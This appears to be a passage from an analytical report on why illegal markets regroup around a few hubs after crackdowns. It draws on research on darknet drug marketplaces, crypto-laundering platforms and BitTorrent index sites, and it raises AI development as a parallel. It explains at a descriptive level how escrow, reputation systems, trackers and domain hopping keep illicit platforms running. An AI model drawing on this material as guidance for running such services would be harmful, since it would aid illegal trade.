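# Why illegal activity regroups around a few hubs after crackdowns, and whether AI development would do the same

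## Why illegal trade should scatter and why it often regroups

When police, a court or a company shuts a large illegal service, its users lose their meeting place but usually still have reasons to trade. Some give up, and the rest go elsewhere. If they gather on one large successor instead of spreading over many small services, the authorities have another target. In May 2025 the messaging service Telegram removed the channels of Haowang Guarantee and Xinbi, two marketplaces where Chinese-speaking money launderers found customers and settled deals through a middleman. According to TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), sellers and their business moved to a smaller rival, Tudou, whose inflows rose to about $70 million a week. Xinbi reappeared under its old Telegram name, and its daily inflows grew by about 90%.

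A *hub* is a service, site, group or facility through which a large share of an activity passes. *Displacement* is the movement of an activity to another place, service or method after a crackdown, and *regrouping* is the return of users or trade to one or a few hubs after a crackdown has scattered them. Displacement can happen without regrouping, as it would have if the launderers had ended up in a thousand private chats. Hubs also depend on *upstream services* for hosting, messaging or payment. Telegram was one of these, so a single decision by the company could close two marketplaces. A *sanctuary* is a territory whose authorities do not act against a hub that others want closed.

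The same question would arise for artificial intelligence if governments restricted its development, and the answer may differ between training new models and copying existing ones. A *frontier training run*, the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time, takes a great deal of money and hardware. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can copy it with little more than a download, then run and modify it.

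### Why illegal firms stay small

The economist Peter Reuter's *Disorganized Crime* (1983) is a study of bookmaking, loansharking and the "numbers" (an illegal lottery) that drew on police files, confiscated records and interviews. In New York he found many small businesses, often short-lived, and open competition in large parts of all three trades. This contradicted American officials' decades-old belief that a single criminal group, backed by violence or bribed police, controlled the illegal markets of a typical city. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it could not identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could turn to.

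Reuter set out the reasons at length in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985). He started from *economies of scale*, the fall in cost per unit as an operation grows and spreads its fixed costs over more units, and used beer as his example. A 10,000-gallon vat holds ten times as much as a 1,000-gallon vat of the same shape but needs only about 4.6 times the metal. Advertising on television to ten million drinkers costs less than ten times as much as advertising to one million. Reuter thought that if Congress banned beer again, nobody would keep brewing it in large, conspicuous plants.

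The first obstacle to a large illegal business is that each extra employee is a possible informant. Police let minor participants go free in return for evidence against more important ones, as everybody in the trade knows, and the owner is the person most worth informing on. A heroin wholesaler might hide his name from the people who dilute the drug and have them wait in a certain café every Thursday for instructions. He can buy loyalty with high wages or enforce it with threats, but workers who are threatened want extra pay for the danger of a false accusation. Keeping them in small separate groups is safer but gives up the savings that a single large workplace would bring. Customers are a worse danger because they are numerous, careless and not very loyal.

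Illegal firms also struggle to borrow. A legal firm can borrow against audited accounts and assets that a court will let the lender seize. An illegal firm has neither, and its debts may become uncollectable if its owner dies or goes to prison. Lenders cannot tell a careful bookmaker from a reckless one, so they charge both a high rate. The careful ones then decline to borrow, and the rate rises again because the remaining borrowers are riskier. Reuter thought the lack of outside credit was possibly the strongest limit on growth, since a firm must expand out of its own profits. This can hold back a numbers bank for years, but it hardly slows a heroin importer, who may double his capital with each successful deal.

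Finally, advertising informs the police as well as the public. Rivals can counterfeit a brand name, and no court will stop them. Customers are loyal to the street seller they know, and the enterprise behind the seller builds up no goodwill that it could sell or leave to heirs.

These handicaps are expensive. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, cites an estimate by RAND researchers that the untaxed price of marijuana might fall by as much as 80% if producers could make it openly at industrial scale. Part of that gap, though, is presumably compensation for the risk of arrest.

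Reuter argued that a ban makes firms smaller than they would otherwise be, not that they must be tiny, and he allowed for exceptions. In Miami around 1950, one group controlled bookmaking by using corrupt police and the wire service that bookmakers relied on for information, so it had both a sanctuary and a controlled upstream service. A police force can safely sell a monopoly only if it has sole jurisdiction, because otherwise the favoured operator becomes conspicuous and honest agencies come after him. Reuter and Tonry (2020), in *Organized Crime*, similarly argued that organised criminals do control markets in some times and places, but that on the whole there is less to them than films suggest.

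In *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (2007), the criminologists Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit described a related tension, between efficiency and security within a single group. In an efficient network, people have many direct contacts and messages travel fast, often through a few well-connected members whose arrest would expose the rest. A secure network has few direct contacts and long chains of communication, so it works slowly. They argued that the balance depends on how soon the group must act. Terrorists preparing one operation can wait, so they favour security, while traffickers need regular income and lean towards efficiency. Anyone who trades every day is therefore under pressure to accept some exposure.

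### What pulls trade together

Online marketplaces avoid several of the handicaps Reuter describes. They run on Tor, a network that makes a site and its visitors hard to trace by passing traffic through a chain of encrypted relays. Customers know only a web address and a pseudonym, so they can tell police little. The site also serves as advertising. Independent sellers hold the stock and post the parcels, so the operator can serve a large market with a small staff.

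With those limits loosened, larger sites benefit from ordinary economies of scale. Writing the software, hiding the servers and paying moderators cost almost as much for a thousand users as for fifty thousand, so a larger site can charge less or offer more. Reuter's caution still applies where the fixed cost is physical equipment, because police can seize it, and the risk is greatest for the trades that need the most equipment.

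Illegal trade also regroups because of the *network effect*, the rise in a service's value to each user as more people use it. Sellers go where the buyers are, which gives buyers more choice there and attracts more of them. Silk Road, which opened in 2011 as the first marketplace of this type on Tor, set the pattern for its successors. *Online Black-Markets* describes these successors as two-sided platforms, businesses that make money by bringing two groups together.

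The need for trust is an even stronger reason for illegal trade to regroup. The economist George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, some of them bad ("lemons"). Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car is then worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars below quality 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. At a price of 0.75, the better cars among them leave the market, average quality drops to 0.375, and a buyer now values a car at about 0.56. The same happens at every price, so nobody trades at all.

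Akerlof counted this lost business as the main cost of dishonesty, larger than the sums that cheats take. Someone ordering cocaine by post from a pseudonymous stranger faces a severe form of the problem he described, since the parcel may contain anything or never arrive. Legal markets address the problem with guarantees, brand names and licences. Akerlof observed that such remedies rarely come from many tiny traders, so "concentrations of power" can form around the remedies. Distrust produced hubs in India's legal economy, where outside investors who feared fraud put their money into ventures run by established managing agencies with a reputation for honesty. One survey found that these agencies controlled about two-thirds of the assets of public limited companies.

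### How a marketplace replaces the courts

The main substitute for a court is *escrow*, an arrangement in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods or service arrive. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) describes how it works on drug marketplaces. The buyer pays bitcoin into an account on the site. When she orders, the site moves the price into a wallet that it controls, and the seller mails the goods. The site pays the seller when the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived, or automatically after a few weeks if she doesn't respond. If she complains, the larger sites often offer mediation. She can also leave a rating, which later buyers see beside the seller's listings.

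*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017), a study of the Agora marketplace, notes that some sellers bypassed the system by insisting on payment before delivery. A buyer who pays first has only the seller's rating to go on, so the rating is worth money, and Eschenbaum and Liebert found a way to measure its value.

In 2014 and early 2015 Agora and a rival, Evolution, together held more than 90% of the market. In March 2015 Evolution's administrators took about $34 million in an *exit scam*, in which a marketplace's operators close it and keep the money it holds for users. Sellers who moved to Agora had to open new accounts without ratings, but many kept the same public encryption key, so Eschenbaum and Liebert could recognise them. The sellers' prices fell by up to 9%. The discount was deepest after seven to nine weeks and had gone after twelve or thirteen, about the time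 a new seller needs to earn a high rating. Sellers lost roughly $4,800 each on average.

Earlier studies, using simpler statistical comparisons, had found much smaller effects. This evidence is better because the closure was sudden, so sellers did not choose when to lose their ratings. But it covers only one event and only the sellers who stayed in business, most of whom were well rated. It does show that a seller's reputation is partly tied to the hub. A good seller therefore has reason to stay while the hub lasts and, once it closes, to rebuild wherever buyers will leave reviews fastest.

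Forums that trade in hacking tools rely more on people than on software. On the Russian-language forum exploit.in, according to *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), members expect deals to go "strictly through guarantor", a trusted intermediary who holds the money and rules on disputes. Moderators close the threads of sellers who break the rule and demand a security deposit before reopening them. This system is a rough substitute for contract law. *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks* examined Darkode, an English-language forum that vetted its members, and still found many disputes, most of them against sellers who had delivered nothing or something poor. Moderators acted as semi-formal judges with some success, but many victims could only accept the loss and avoid the cheat in future.

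All of this works better in a large market. A buyer learns more from five hundred reviews than from five, and a seller with five hundred has more future business to lose by cheating. A small forum can barely cover the fixed cost of competent moderators and guarantors.

A marketplace's size does not protect its users from its operators, however. Evolution's operators stole from users even though it was the largest marketplace of its day and had a reputation for stability. Suppose a marketplace charges a 5% fee and holds each payment for two weeks. Stealing the payments it holds at any time would bring in as much as 40 weeks of fees. An operator who expects arrest within months therefore has much less reason to stay honest than one who expects to last for years. This comparison is the same for a market of any size, except that a large site keeps more of its fees as profit. Police pressure shortens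 a hub's expected life and so makes theft more tempting to its operators.

### A model of the choice

A formula can put the pull of a hub and the danger of it side by side. The model below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let *s* be the share of all users who use a given hub. One user's gain from joining it is

a + b·s − L·(r + k·s)

Here *a* is the value of any hub, however small, and *b* is the strength of the network effect. *L* is what the user loses if the hub falls, such as money in escrow, a rating, or perhaps her freedom. The chance of a fall has a fixed part, *r*, and a part that grows with the hub's share at rate *k*, because police and thieves prefer big targets.

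If a = 5, b = 10, L = 20, r = 0.02 and k = 0.1, a hub with 90% of users gives each of them 5 + 9 − 20 × (0.02 + 0.09) = 11.8. A hub with 10% gives each of its users 5.4, so users drift to the large one. If k is 0.6 instead, the small hub gives each user more.

| How fast risk rises with size | Gain at a hub with 90% of users | Gain at a hub with 10% of users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 11.8 | 5.4 | users concentrate |
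| k = 0.6 | 2.8 | 4.4 | users spread out |

Rearranging the terms gives (a − L·r) + (b − L·k)·s, so users concentrate when b exceeds L·k. With these numbers, the tipping point is k = 0.5. The fixed risk r doesn't affect the choice between hubs. Enforcement that falls equally on all hubs makes them all less attractive and may drive some people out of the trade, but only enforcement that falls harder on the largest hubs scatters those who remain. A sanctuary has the opposite effect because it keeps k close to zero for the hub it shelters.

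Reuter's bookmakers fit the lower row. A bettor gains little from the presence of other bettors, so b is small, and a bigger business has more potential witnesses, which makes k larger. An online marketplace has a large b, and its pseudonymous users can cut L by keeping little money on the site. This makes users safer but also makes one dominant hub more likely.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that all users are alike and that each uses only one hub, though many sellers keep accounts on several. It also can't be used to predict which hub will win when b exceeds L·k. Just after a closure, the surviving hubs may all be small and nearly equal in size, and a forum recommendation or two weeks of technical trouble could determine which one wins.

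### Measuring concentration, and how far to trust the figures

The number of hubs is a poor measure of concentration. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite a survey of 88 drug marketplaces active between 2011 and 2015, most of them tiny and short-lived, while a few large ones did nearly all the business. The simplest useful measure is the *leading share*, the percentage of an activity that passes through its largest hub. The Herfindahl index also counts the smaller hubs. It is the sum of every hub's squared share, and equals 1 for a monopoly. Suppose three hubs hold 40%, 40% and 20% of one market, and in another market one hub holds 40% and six hold 10% each. The leading share is 40% in both, but the index is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36 in the first and 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22 in the second, which is less concentrated.

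Both measures depend on which sites are counted as part of the market. Hydra, for years the dominant Russian-language drug marketplace, had a larger share among Russian-language sites than among all sites worldwide.

The raw data are a worse problem. Most figures on illegal online trade come from companies such as TRM Labs, Chainalysis and Elliptic, which sell tracing services to police, banks and exchanges. They read public records of cryptocurrency payments, group addresses that seem to have one owner, and put names to the groups. Transparency International U.S. (2026) advises readers to treat the totals as directional rather than definitive. The companies call them minimums, and their later revisions support this. Chainalysis, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), raised its estimate of illicit inflows for 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. TRM Labs first estimated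 $34.8 billion for 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*, and TRM's own 2026 report lists $73.3 billion.

Revisions on that scale can reverse an apparent trend. Chainalysis's first figure for 2024 was $40.9 billion, which appeared to be a fall from the year before. Gizmodo reported that Chainalysis later raised it to $57.2 billion, which was an increase.

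Grouping the addresses is the weak step. The usual rule assumes that addresses which jointly fund one payment belong to one owner. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule against address lists that European crypto companies must by law give to the authorities. Judged on whole groups, precision was 0.36 and recall 0.44, so roughly a third of the addresses in a group belonged there, and the group included less than half of the addresses it should have. The results may differ for illegal markets and commercial tracing, because the test covered legal companies and commercial tracers combine the rule with other evidence. Still, *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) found that incomplete grouping distorts estimates of the money flowing from drug marketplaces to exchanges by at least 11% to 14%.

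*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) is the most direct check on a commercial product. It compares Chainalysis's labels with the internal records of three services that police had seized: BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, so what the company attributes to a hub very probably belongs to it. But the labels' accuracy as a lower bound ranged from 24.54% to 94.85%, so totals based on them are too low. Shares are less reliable still, because the undercount is uneven. If coverage differed that much between two hubs of equal size, the better-covered one would appear to hold 79% of their joint trade.

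Different companies' estimates for the same hub can also differ. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*, cites Elliptic's estimate that Tudou and Xinbi together came to handle close to $2 billion a month. TRM Labs puts Tudou at $70 million a week, or about $300 million a month, which would leave some $1.7 billion a month for Xinbi. At that rate, Xinbi would have handled $5.9 billion in under four months, but TRM Labs gives that figure as Xinbi's total for its whole review of 2024 and 2025.

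These errors are likely to be largest just after a crackdown, when accurate figures matter most. Tracers have had years to label the old hub but only weeks to label its successors, so early figures will tend to show trade shrinking or scattering even where it has already regrouped. TRM Labs reports that drug sales through sellers' own shops fell by more than 60% in 2025, to about $1 billion, while marketplaces grew. It says sellers may have moved to marketplaces for security, or may have changed their payment addresses too often for the company to follow. Tracing is also getting harder, as nearly half of the 21 drug marketplaces that opened that year accept only Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom.

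## File sharing after Napster

Researchers can measure illegal file sharing without tracing payments, by joining the networks, searching them as any user would and counting the results. Their figures are therefore more reliable than those for drug sales or money laundering, though the most thorough date from 2000 to 2011. Free sharing needs no escrow, which removes one reason to gather on a single site. But users still have to find a file and judge whether it is genuine, and hubs kept forming to meet those two needs.

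### What each system centralised

Napster let people copy songs directly from one another's computers, but the company's servers held a single list of who had which song. Shutting down that list would shut down the service, and US courts effectively did so in 2001, as Liang, Kumar and colleagues recount in *Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (2005).

Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, had no central list of files. A search went from the user's computer to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs, until a counter inside the message ran down. This left no central server to seize, but every search used many people's bandwidth. Clip2 DSS, which monitored the network, reported that Gnutella's traffic reached the capacity of a dial-up modem in August 2000. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Free riding on Gnutella white paper*, Finney (2000) found it amazing in retrospect that Napster had done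 so well.

Gnutella was also less dispersed than its design suggests. *Free riding on Gnutella* (Adar and Huberman, 2000) sampled the network's messages for 24 hours and found that almost 70% of users shared no files, while the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all search responses. The sample covers only that day and doesn't count completed downloads. Adar and Huberman feared that such systems might collapse, but a later theoretical model, *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks*, found that they can work well despite heavy free riding. Gnutella lasted for years. It had no central index, but rights holders could still sue the company behind LimeWire, one of the best-known programs for using it, which closed under legal pressure in 2010.

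Kazaa was a compromise between the two designs. Its software turned some users' computers, usually those with better connections, into "supernodes". Each supernode connected to about 115 ordinary computers on average, kept a small index of their files, and forwarded searches to other supernodes. Liang and colleagues estimated that there were 20,000 to 30,000 supernodes at any time in 2004, each lasting about two and a half hours. Kazaa had more than three million active users on a typical day. Lawsuits against the company achieved little because its owners had an elusive international corporate structure. The music industry also sued individual users, which by some estimates cut illegal sharing by 20%.

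### Fake files and the return of curation

Record companies also sabotaged file sharing by paying firms such as Overpeer to flood Kazaa with damaged copies of new songs, often with a stretch of noise in the middle. People who downloaded the fakes unknowingly shared them with others.

To measure how many shared copies were fake, Liang and colleagues built a crawler that could query nearly every supernode within an hour. They searched for seven songs then high in the charts, and classed a version as fake if the software could not play it or if its length differed by more than 10% from the CD's. On 1 May 2004 they found between 174,000 and 1.8 million copies of each song. Among each song's most common versions, the share of fake copies ranged from 19% for "Ocean Avenue" to 77% for "My Band". For two of the songs, they also listened to every version that had passed the test and found that 7%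 and 8% were fake, so the true rates were somewhat higher. For three of five older hits checked for comparison, fewer than 2% of copies were bad, so careless copying by users can't explain the figures for new songs.

Kazaa let users rate files, but fewer than 2% of the copies had a rating. The saboteurs also seem to have rated their own fakes highly, since about half of the favourably rated copies of "My Band" were bad. This is Akerlof's problem again, except that users wasted time rather than money. Some users responded by posting the digital fingerprints of files on websites and message boards so that others could recognise a particular version. This created demand for a trusted central database of fingerprints, even though the network had been built to have no centre. Liang and colleagues pointed out that such a database would cost money to maintain and could itself become the target of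 a lawsuit.

### Why BitTorrent users still need an index

BitTorrent, released in 2001, cuts a file into pieces that downloaders pass to one another, so no central server has to hold the file. The people sharing a file at a given moment form a *torrent*. A newcomer has to find out which torrent has the file she wants and who is in it.

A user finds a torrent through an *index site*, a searchable catalogue where uploaders post small "torrent files" with a title and description. A torrent file contains the addresses of one or more trackers and fingerprints of the pieces being shared, which the user's software checks to reject damaged ones. A *tracker* is a server that keeps a list of each torrent's participants but stores none of the film or music. When a program requests participants, the tracker sends a random batch, typically 50.

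A *distributed hash table* does the tracker's work without a dedicated server. Participants' programs hold the lists, with each program storing a small part. The key to each list is the torrent's identifier, a long code calculated from the contents of the torrent file. A program that has the code queries the machines it knows, which direct it to others whose entries lie closer to the code, until it reaches one with the list. Participants can also swap the addresses of others in the same torrent, a method called peer exchange. A *magnet link* is a web link that contains the code, so the index site doesn't have to store the torrent file. The downloader's software uses the code to find participants and gets the fingerprints from them.

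The hash table matches codes, but someone looking for last night's episode knows only its title and has to get the code elsewhere, in practice from a site with a search box. They also want some assurance that the code leads to the episode and not to malware. An index site provides this by showing uploaders' names and readers' comments and by deleting fakes. It can therefore drop its tracker and torrent files and remain a hub. All this applies to any file, including the parameters of an open-weight AI model.

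### How concentrated BitTorrent was

Zhang, Dhungel and colleagues (2011), in *Unraveling the BitTorrent Ecosystem*, measured these parts separately. From July 2008 to April 2009 they copied the listings of five popular English-language index sites. Over about twelve hours on 22 April 2009, they queried every tracker in those listings to find who was sharing what. They found 4.6 million torrents, 1.2 million of which had at least one participant, and 38,996 tracker addresses, only 728 of which were active.

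The Pirate Bay, a Swedish index site that also ran trackers, was tracking 90% of the active torrents. A torrent can use several trackers at once, though, and only 23% relied on The Pirate Bay's alone, so the 90% is not a share in the usual sense. User registrations are a clearer measure, and The Pirate Bay had about three-quarters of those at the twenty largest tracker organisations, more than thirteen times as many as the next largest.

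Its catalogue was easier to replace. The Pirate Bay listed 53.5% of active torrents, but only 3.6% of active torrents were listed there and on none of the other four sites. The 3.6% covers only existing listings, so it probably understates the harm that losing the catalogue would have done to new ones. Users had posted every listing on The Pirate Bay directly, while a rival called Torrent Reactor had copied 98% of its listings from other sites. Copying can preserve old listings, but it depends on other sites to attract uploaders.

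Zhang and colleagues also tested whether distributed hash tables could replace the trackers. In six torrents of different sizes, between 60% and 74% of participants belonged to one of two hash tables, which could not communicate with each other. The team expected large torrents to survive without The Pirate Bay's trackers but many small ones to suffer, and 82% of torrents had ten participants or fewer.

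The supply of files was concentrated too. Cuevas, Kaune and colleagues (2010), in *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven?*, watched for new files on The Pirate Bay and its rival Mininova. They contacted each file's tracker immediately and, where they could, identified the one participant who already had the whole file. In their largest sample, about 38,400 torrents on The Pirate Bay in April and May 2010, about 100 publishers accounted for two-thirds of the files and three-quarters of the downloads. Twenty-two of the top 100 also shared an upstream service, uploading from machines at one hosting company, OVH.

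The count of 100 is approximate because some of these publishers were anti-piracy agencies and malware spreaders using about 1,030 hacked or throwaway accounts. They posted 30% of the files and drew 25% of the downloads. The leading genuine uploaders posted 37% of the files and drew half of the downloads. About half of these uploaders promoted their own websites, often members-only torrent sites that earned money from adverts, donations and paid access. Cuevas and colleagues thought that removing these few uploaders would transform BitTorrent. That assumes nobody would have replaced them, which the history of the index sites makes doubtful.

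### Where users went after each closure

Swedish police seized The Pirate Bay's servers in 2006, but the site was back three days later, according to a retrospective on the news site TorrentFreak (Van der Sar, 2025, *2025: Two Decades of Piracy Reporting*). In 2009 a court sentenced The Pirate Bay's founders to prison and fined them millions of dollars, but the site kept running.

That November The Pirate Bay switched off its tracker, saying that hash tables and peer exchange had made it unnecessary. But by mid-2010, most of the torrents that Cuevas and colleagues studied used a single new tracker, OpenBitTorrent. Activity had regrouped within months, even though a technical substitute existed. Trackers still had advantages, since torrent files contain their addresses and asking a server directly is faster than searching through strangers' computers.

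In November 2009, a court order made Mininova, then the most visited English-language index site, delete its infringing listings. By December, The Pirate Bay had moved from second place to first. Swedish police raided a data centre in December 2014 and took The Pirate Bay offline for several weeks. By 2016, KickassTorrents was the most visited piracy site in the world. That July, US authorities closed it, and Polish police arrested its alleged operator, Artem Vaulin, who later fled.

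Several sites that might have inherited KickassTorrents' users then closed as well. The search engine Torrentz shut within weeks, and TorrentHound soon followed. ExtraTorrent's operators shut it down in 2017, as BTJunkie's had in 2012 after the raid on the file-hosting company Megaupload. A closure can therefore frighten the operators of other hubs, even where it hardly deters users. The Pirate Bay led again for a time, but YTS and 1337x had overtaken it by the start of 2019. TorrentFreak's *Top 10 Most Popular Torrent Sites of 2019* (2019) attributed this to The Pirate Bay's frequent downtime.

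| Date | Most visited English-language index site | What had happened before |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Mininova | The Pirate Bay was second |
| December 2009 | The Pirate Bay | Mininova deleted its infringing listings |
| January 2012 | The Pirate Bay | No comparable closure; Torrentz and KickassTorrents followed |
| July 2016 | KickassTorrents | The 2014 raid took The Pirate Bay offline for weeks |
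| January 2019 | YTS | KickassTorrents, Torrentz and ExtraTorrent closed |
| January 2026 | YTS | TorrentGalaxy disappeared in 2025 |

The table ranks the sites but doesn't give their shares of traffic, and nobody followed individual users from one site to the next. The table also omits Russian, French and other sites with large audiences. Still, one of the two or three largest survivors took the lead each time. In the earlier model, *L* is small here because downloaders have no deposit or seller's rating to lose when an index site closes, so even a modest size advantage is enough to draw them to the same site.

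### Who runs the hubs now

TorrentFreak's *Top 10 Most Popular Torrent Sites 2026* (2026) lists YTS, 1337x and the anime site Nyaa as the top three at the start of 2026, with The Pirate Bay fourth. EXT.to, a newer search engine that gained many users when TorrentGalaxy disappeared, was sixth. The ranking counts single domain names, and The Pirate Bay would compete for first place if its many proxy addresses were included.

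Four of the ten use the name of a site that closed, or a variation on it. The original YTS group shut down in 2015 after a settlement with the film studios, and the present site is an unofficial successor. The group behind today's EZTV hijacked the brand from its founders. RARGB swaps two letters in the name of RARBG, which closed in 2023, and Nyaa is a revival. Reuter observed that illegal firms can't defend a brand in court. Here that speeds up regrouping, because a newcomer can take over a closed site's reputation along with its name. The name is a poor guarantee that the new operator can be trusted, though, as the YTS operator has handed user data to film companies.

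Most of today's public trackers have no business behind them. Volunteers and hobbyists run the largest, and most transfers still rely on trackers despite distributed hash tables (TorrentFreak, 2024). In 2015, weeks after the Pirate Bay raid, a tracker called Demonii passed 30 million connected users while its rivals were down (TorrentFreak, *Top Torrent Tracker Hits Record Breaking 30 Million Peers*). OpenTrackr, now one of the most used trackers, started later that year, when there were few alternatives. It coordinated millions of downloads a day on a ten-year-old machine (TorrentFreak, *Opentrackr Coordinates Millions of Torrent Downloads on an Old Dell Server*). When it needed a new server in 2021, its operator paid with donations and "hobby expenses" (TorrentFreak, *OpenTrackr Orders New Server to Keep Millions of Torrent Transfers Going*). Costs are low enough that one person can serve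 a large part of the world's torrents, and another can replace him.

In May 2026, *ngosang/trackerslist*, a list that updates daily, included 91 working public trackers. It doesn't give their shares of traffic, so it provides no figure to compare with the 90% of 2009. Users' software keeps trying to contact old trackers long after they have gone offline. k-ian's post *Resurrecting a dead torrent tracker and finding 3M peers* describes how a programmer set up a tracker at a dead one's address in 2025 and found about three million users still trying to reach it.

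Some groups keep a central server partly to prevent free riding, in which people download without uploading. Members-only trackers require people to upload in proportion to what they download, and Chen and Chu found that this works very well against the free riding that plagues public trackers. But somebody has to keep track of each member's uploads. In France, the members-only YggTorrent ran its own tracker and was by far the largest torrent community in December 2025, when it began charging €86 for unrestricted access (Van der Sar, 2025, *French Torrent Giant YggTorrent Faces User Revolt after Introducing Paid 'Turbo Mode'*). Members protested, but a dominant hub can try this because leaving it is hard.

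Over twenty-five years of closures, search and curation repeatedly regrouped around a few hubs, and trackers did so more loosely. Storage and transfer stayed dispersed because every downloader supplies some of both. Software use was concentrated, with uTorrent holding more than half of users in 2009 and still leading in 2020, according to TorrentFreak's *uTorrent is the Most Used BitTorrent Client By Far*. This did not create a weak point, because such programs have legal uses and many alternatives, and installed copies can keep working without their maker.

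### Streaming sites and their shared suppliers

BitTorrent now carries only a small part of piracy, and most people use streaming sites, according to TorrentFreak's *'Stranger Things' Is The Most Pirated TV Show of 2025*. File sharing was so hard to attack because users supplied the files to one another. With streaming, somebody has to store the video and pay for the bandwidth, which brings back economies of scale in the storage and delivery that BitTorrent had spread among its users.

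Specialist suppliers now offer ready-made video players that any website can embed, so a newcomer can open a streaming site without hosting any films. In its 2026 submission to the US government, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the Hollywood studios, listed VidFast as the supplier of at least 158 sites with about 629 million visits a month in total. About 30 sites relied on Streamed, a supplier of live sport, and their visits rose from 134 million in July 2025 to 463 million in July 2026. These figures come from *MPA Takes Credit for Shutting Down Piracy Giants AnimeFLV and Cineby* (Van der Sar, 2026). The MPA is lobbying for action against the sites, and one viewer can make many visits, but the list of sites that share a supplier is easier to check than the traffic figures.

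Cineby is an example of a site that lost its main suppliers. It had more than 160 million visits in July 2026 but closed over the following weeks. Its operators blamed the loss of their two main video providers about three months earlier. One was probably part of a network that Vietnamese police dismantled, whose seven suspected operators were charged in July. The MPA says its own actions closed Cineby. Both accounts may be true, but losing the providers was not enough to close the site quickly, since it still had a huge audience afterwards. Copycats have already taken its name.

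Streamed closed in October 2026, which affected dozens of sites at once. Its farewell message sent visitors to five rivals (Van der Sar, 2026, *Streamed, the Live Sports Engine Behind Many Pirate Sites, Shuts Down*). Weeks later two more streaming sites, 1Shows and StreamEX, went dark just after an industry coalition asked a court to make Cloudflare, an internet company, identify their operators (Van der Sar, *1Shows and StreamEX Shut Down as ACE Seeks Their Operators' Identities*). One arrest or legal demand can affect 150 seemingly separate websites if they all embed the same player. It is too early to tell whether Streamed's audience will gather around one of the five rivals.

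### Site blocking and legal alternatives

Courts in many countries order internet providers to block piracy sites, and British providers have blocked The Pirate Bay since 2012. Blocking makes a hub look smaller than it is. A site spread across twenty addresses can fall in a ranking that counts each domain separately, even if its catalogue and uploaders stay together. This partly explains why The Pirate Bay ranked fourth in 2026. TorrentFreak thinks blocking does reduce traffic to LimeTorrents, another top-ten site, but doesn't estimate by how much.

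Blocking lists show how quickly the addresses of pirate sites multiply. In May 2026 a Paris court ordered the blocking of six domains that streamed pirated tennis, and by late October the list had grown to 118, as Van der Sar found in *Inside a French Piracy Blocklist*. An American-led operation around the 2026 football World Cup seized more than 1,000 websites and blocked 1,970 domains in 30 days, according to Mann (2026) in *ACE applauds Operation Offsides success*. These figures measure enforcement effort rather than audience size. Speed matters more in live sport, because a stream that comes back the next morning is worth little. The United States has no general site-blocking law, though members of Congress introduced two bills in September 2026, which Van der Sar compares in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*.

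Legal streaming must account for some of the decline of torrents, since it offers the same convenience without the malware. But much of the decline comes from people moving to illegal streaming sites, so the fall in torrent users overstates how many people gave up piracy. Legal services can also increase piracy. In his retrospective, Van der Sar links a revival of BitTorrent piracy to the launch of Disney+ and similar services, which split films and series among several subscriptions. This is a journalist's reading of the timing, but it fits the idea that people leave illegal hubs most readily when one legal service can replace them.

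## English-language drug marketplaces after Silk Road

When a drug marketplace closes, buyers can lose the money it was holding for them, and sellers, known as vendors, can lose ratings that took months to earn. People who use a torrent site lose little more than a way to search for files when it closes. Drug buyers and vendors therefore have more reason than downloaders to stay dispersed, yet they have mostly gathered in one place again. Researchers can also follow them from one marketplace to the next through public records of bitcoin payments, which nobody could do with visitors to torrent sites.

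### What buyers, vendors and operators do

An anonymous marketplace works much like eBay, with escrow and reviews in place of courts. Buyers can encrypt their delivery addresses with the vendor's public PGP key, a published code that lets anyone write a message only the vendor can read. The vendor can also sign messages with a matching private key, and other people can check the signature but can't forge it. This lets a vendor who reappears on another site prove that he is the same seller.

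Marketplace operators run the servers, take a commission and rule on disputes. They also decide what vendors compete on. The two creators of Empire, a large marketplace that ran from 2018 to 2020, let buyers rate vendors on how well they hid the drugs they shipped, according to the US Department of Justice's *Co-Creator of Dark Web Marketplace Sentenced to 40 Years in Federal Prison* (2026).

Users have to trust the operators with their money, as well as one another. Some sites reduce the risk of operators stealing it by using multisignature escrow, which typically requires two of three parties (buyer, vendor and site) to approve a payment, so the operators can't take it alone. Users also rely on outside directories, forums and search engines to learn which marketplaces are still open.

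### From Silk Road to TorZon

The FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013 and arrested its operator, Ross Ulbricht. A successor called Silk Road 2.0 opened within weeks. Before the end of the year, the administrator of a rival site, Sheep Marketplace, disappeared with $100 million of users' money. In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed Silk Road 2.0 and several other sites in Operation Onymous. Most of the trade then went to Agora and Evolution, until Evolution's operators disappeared with their users' deposits in March 2015. AlphaBay was the leading site by the end of 2015.

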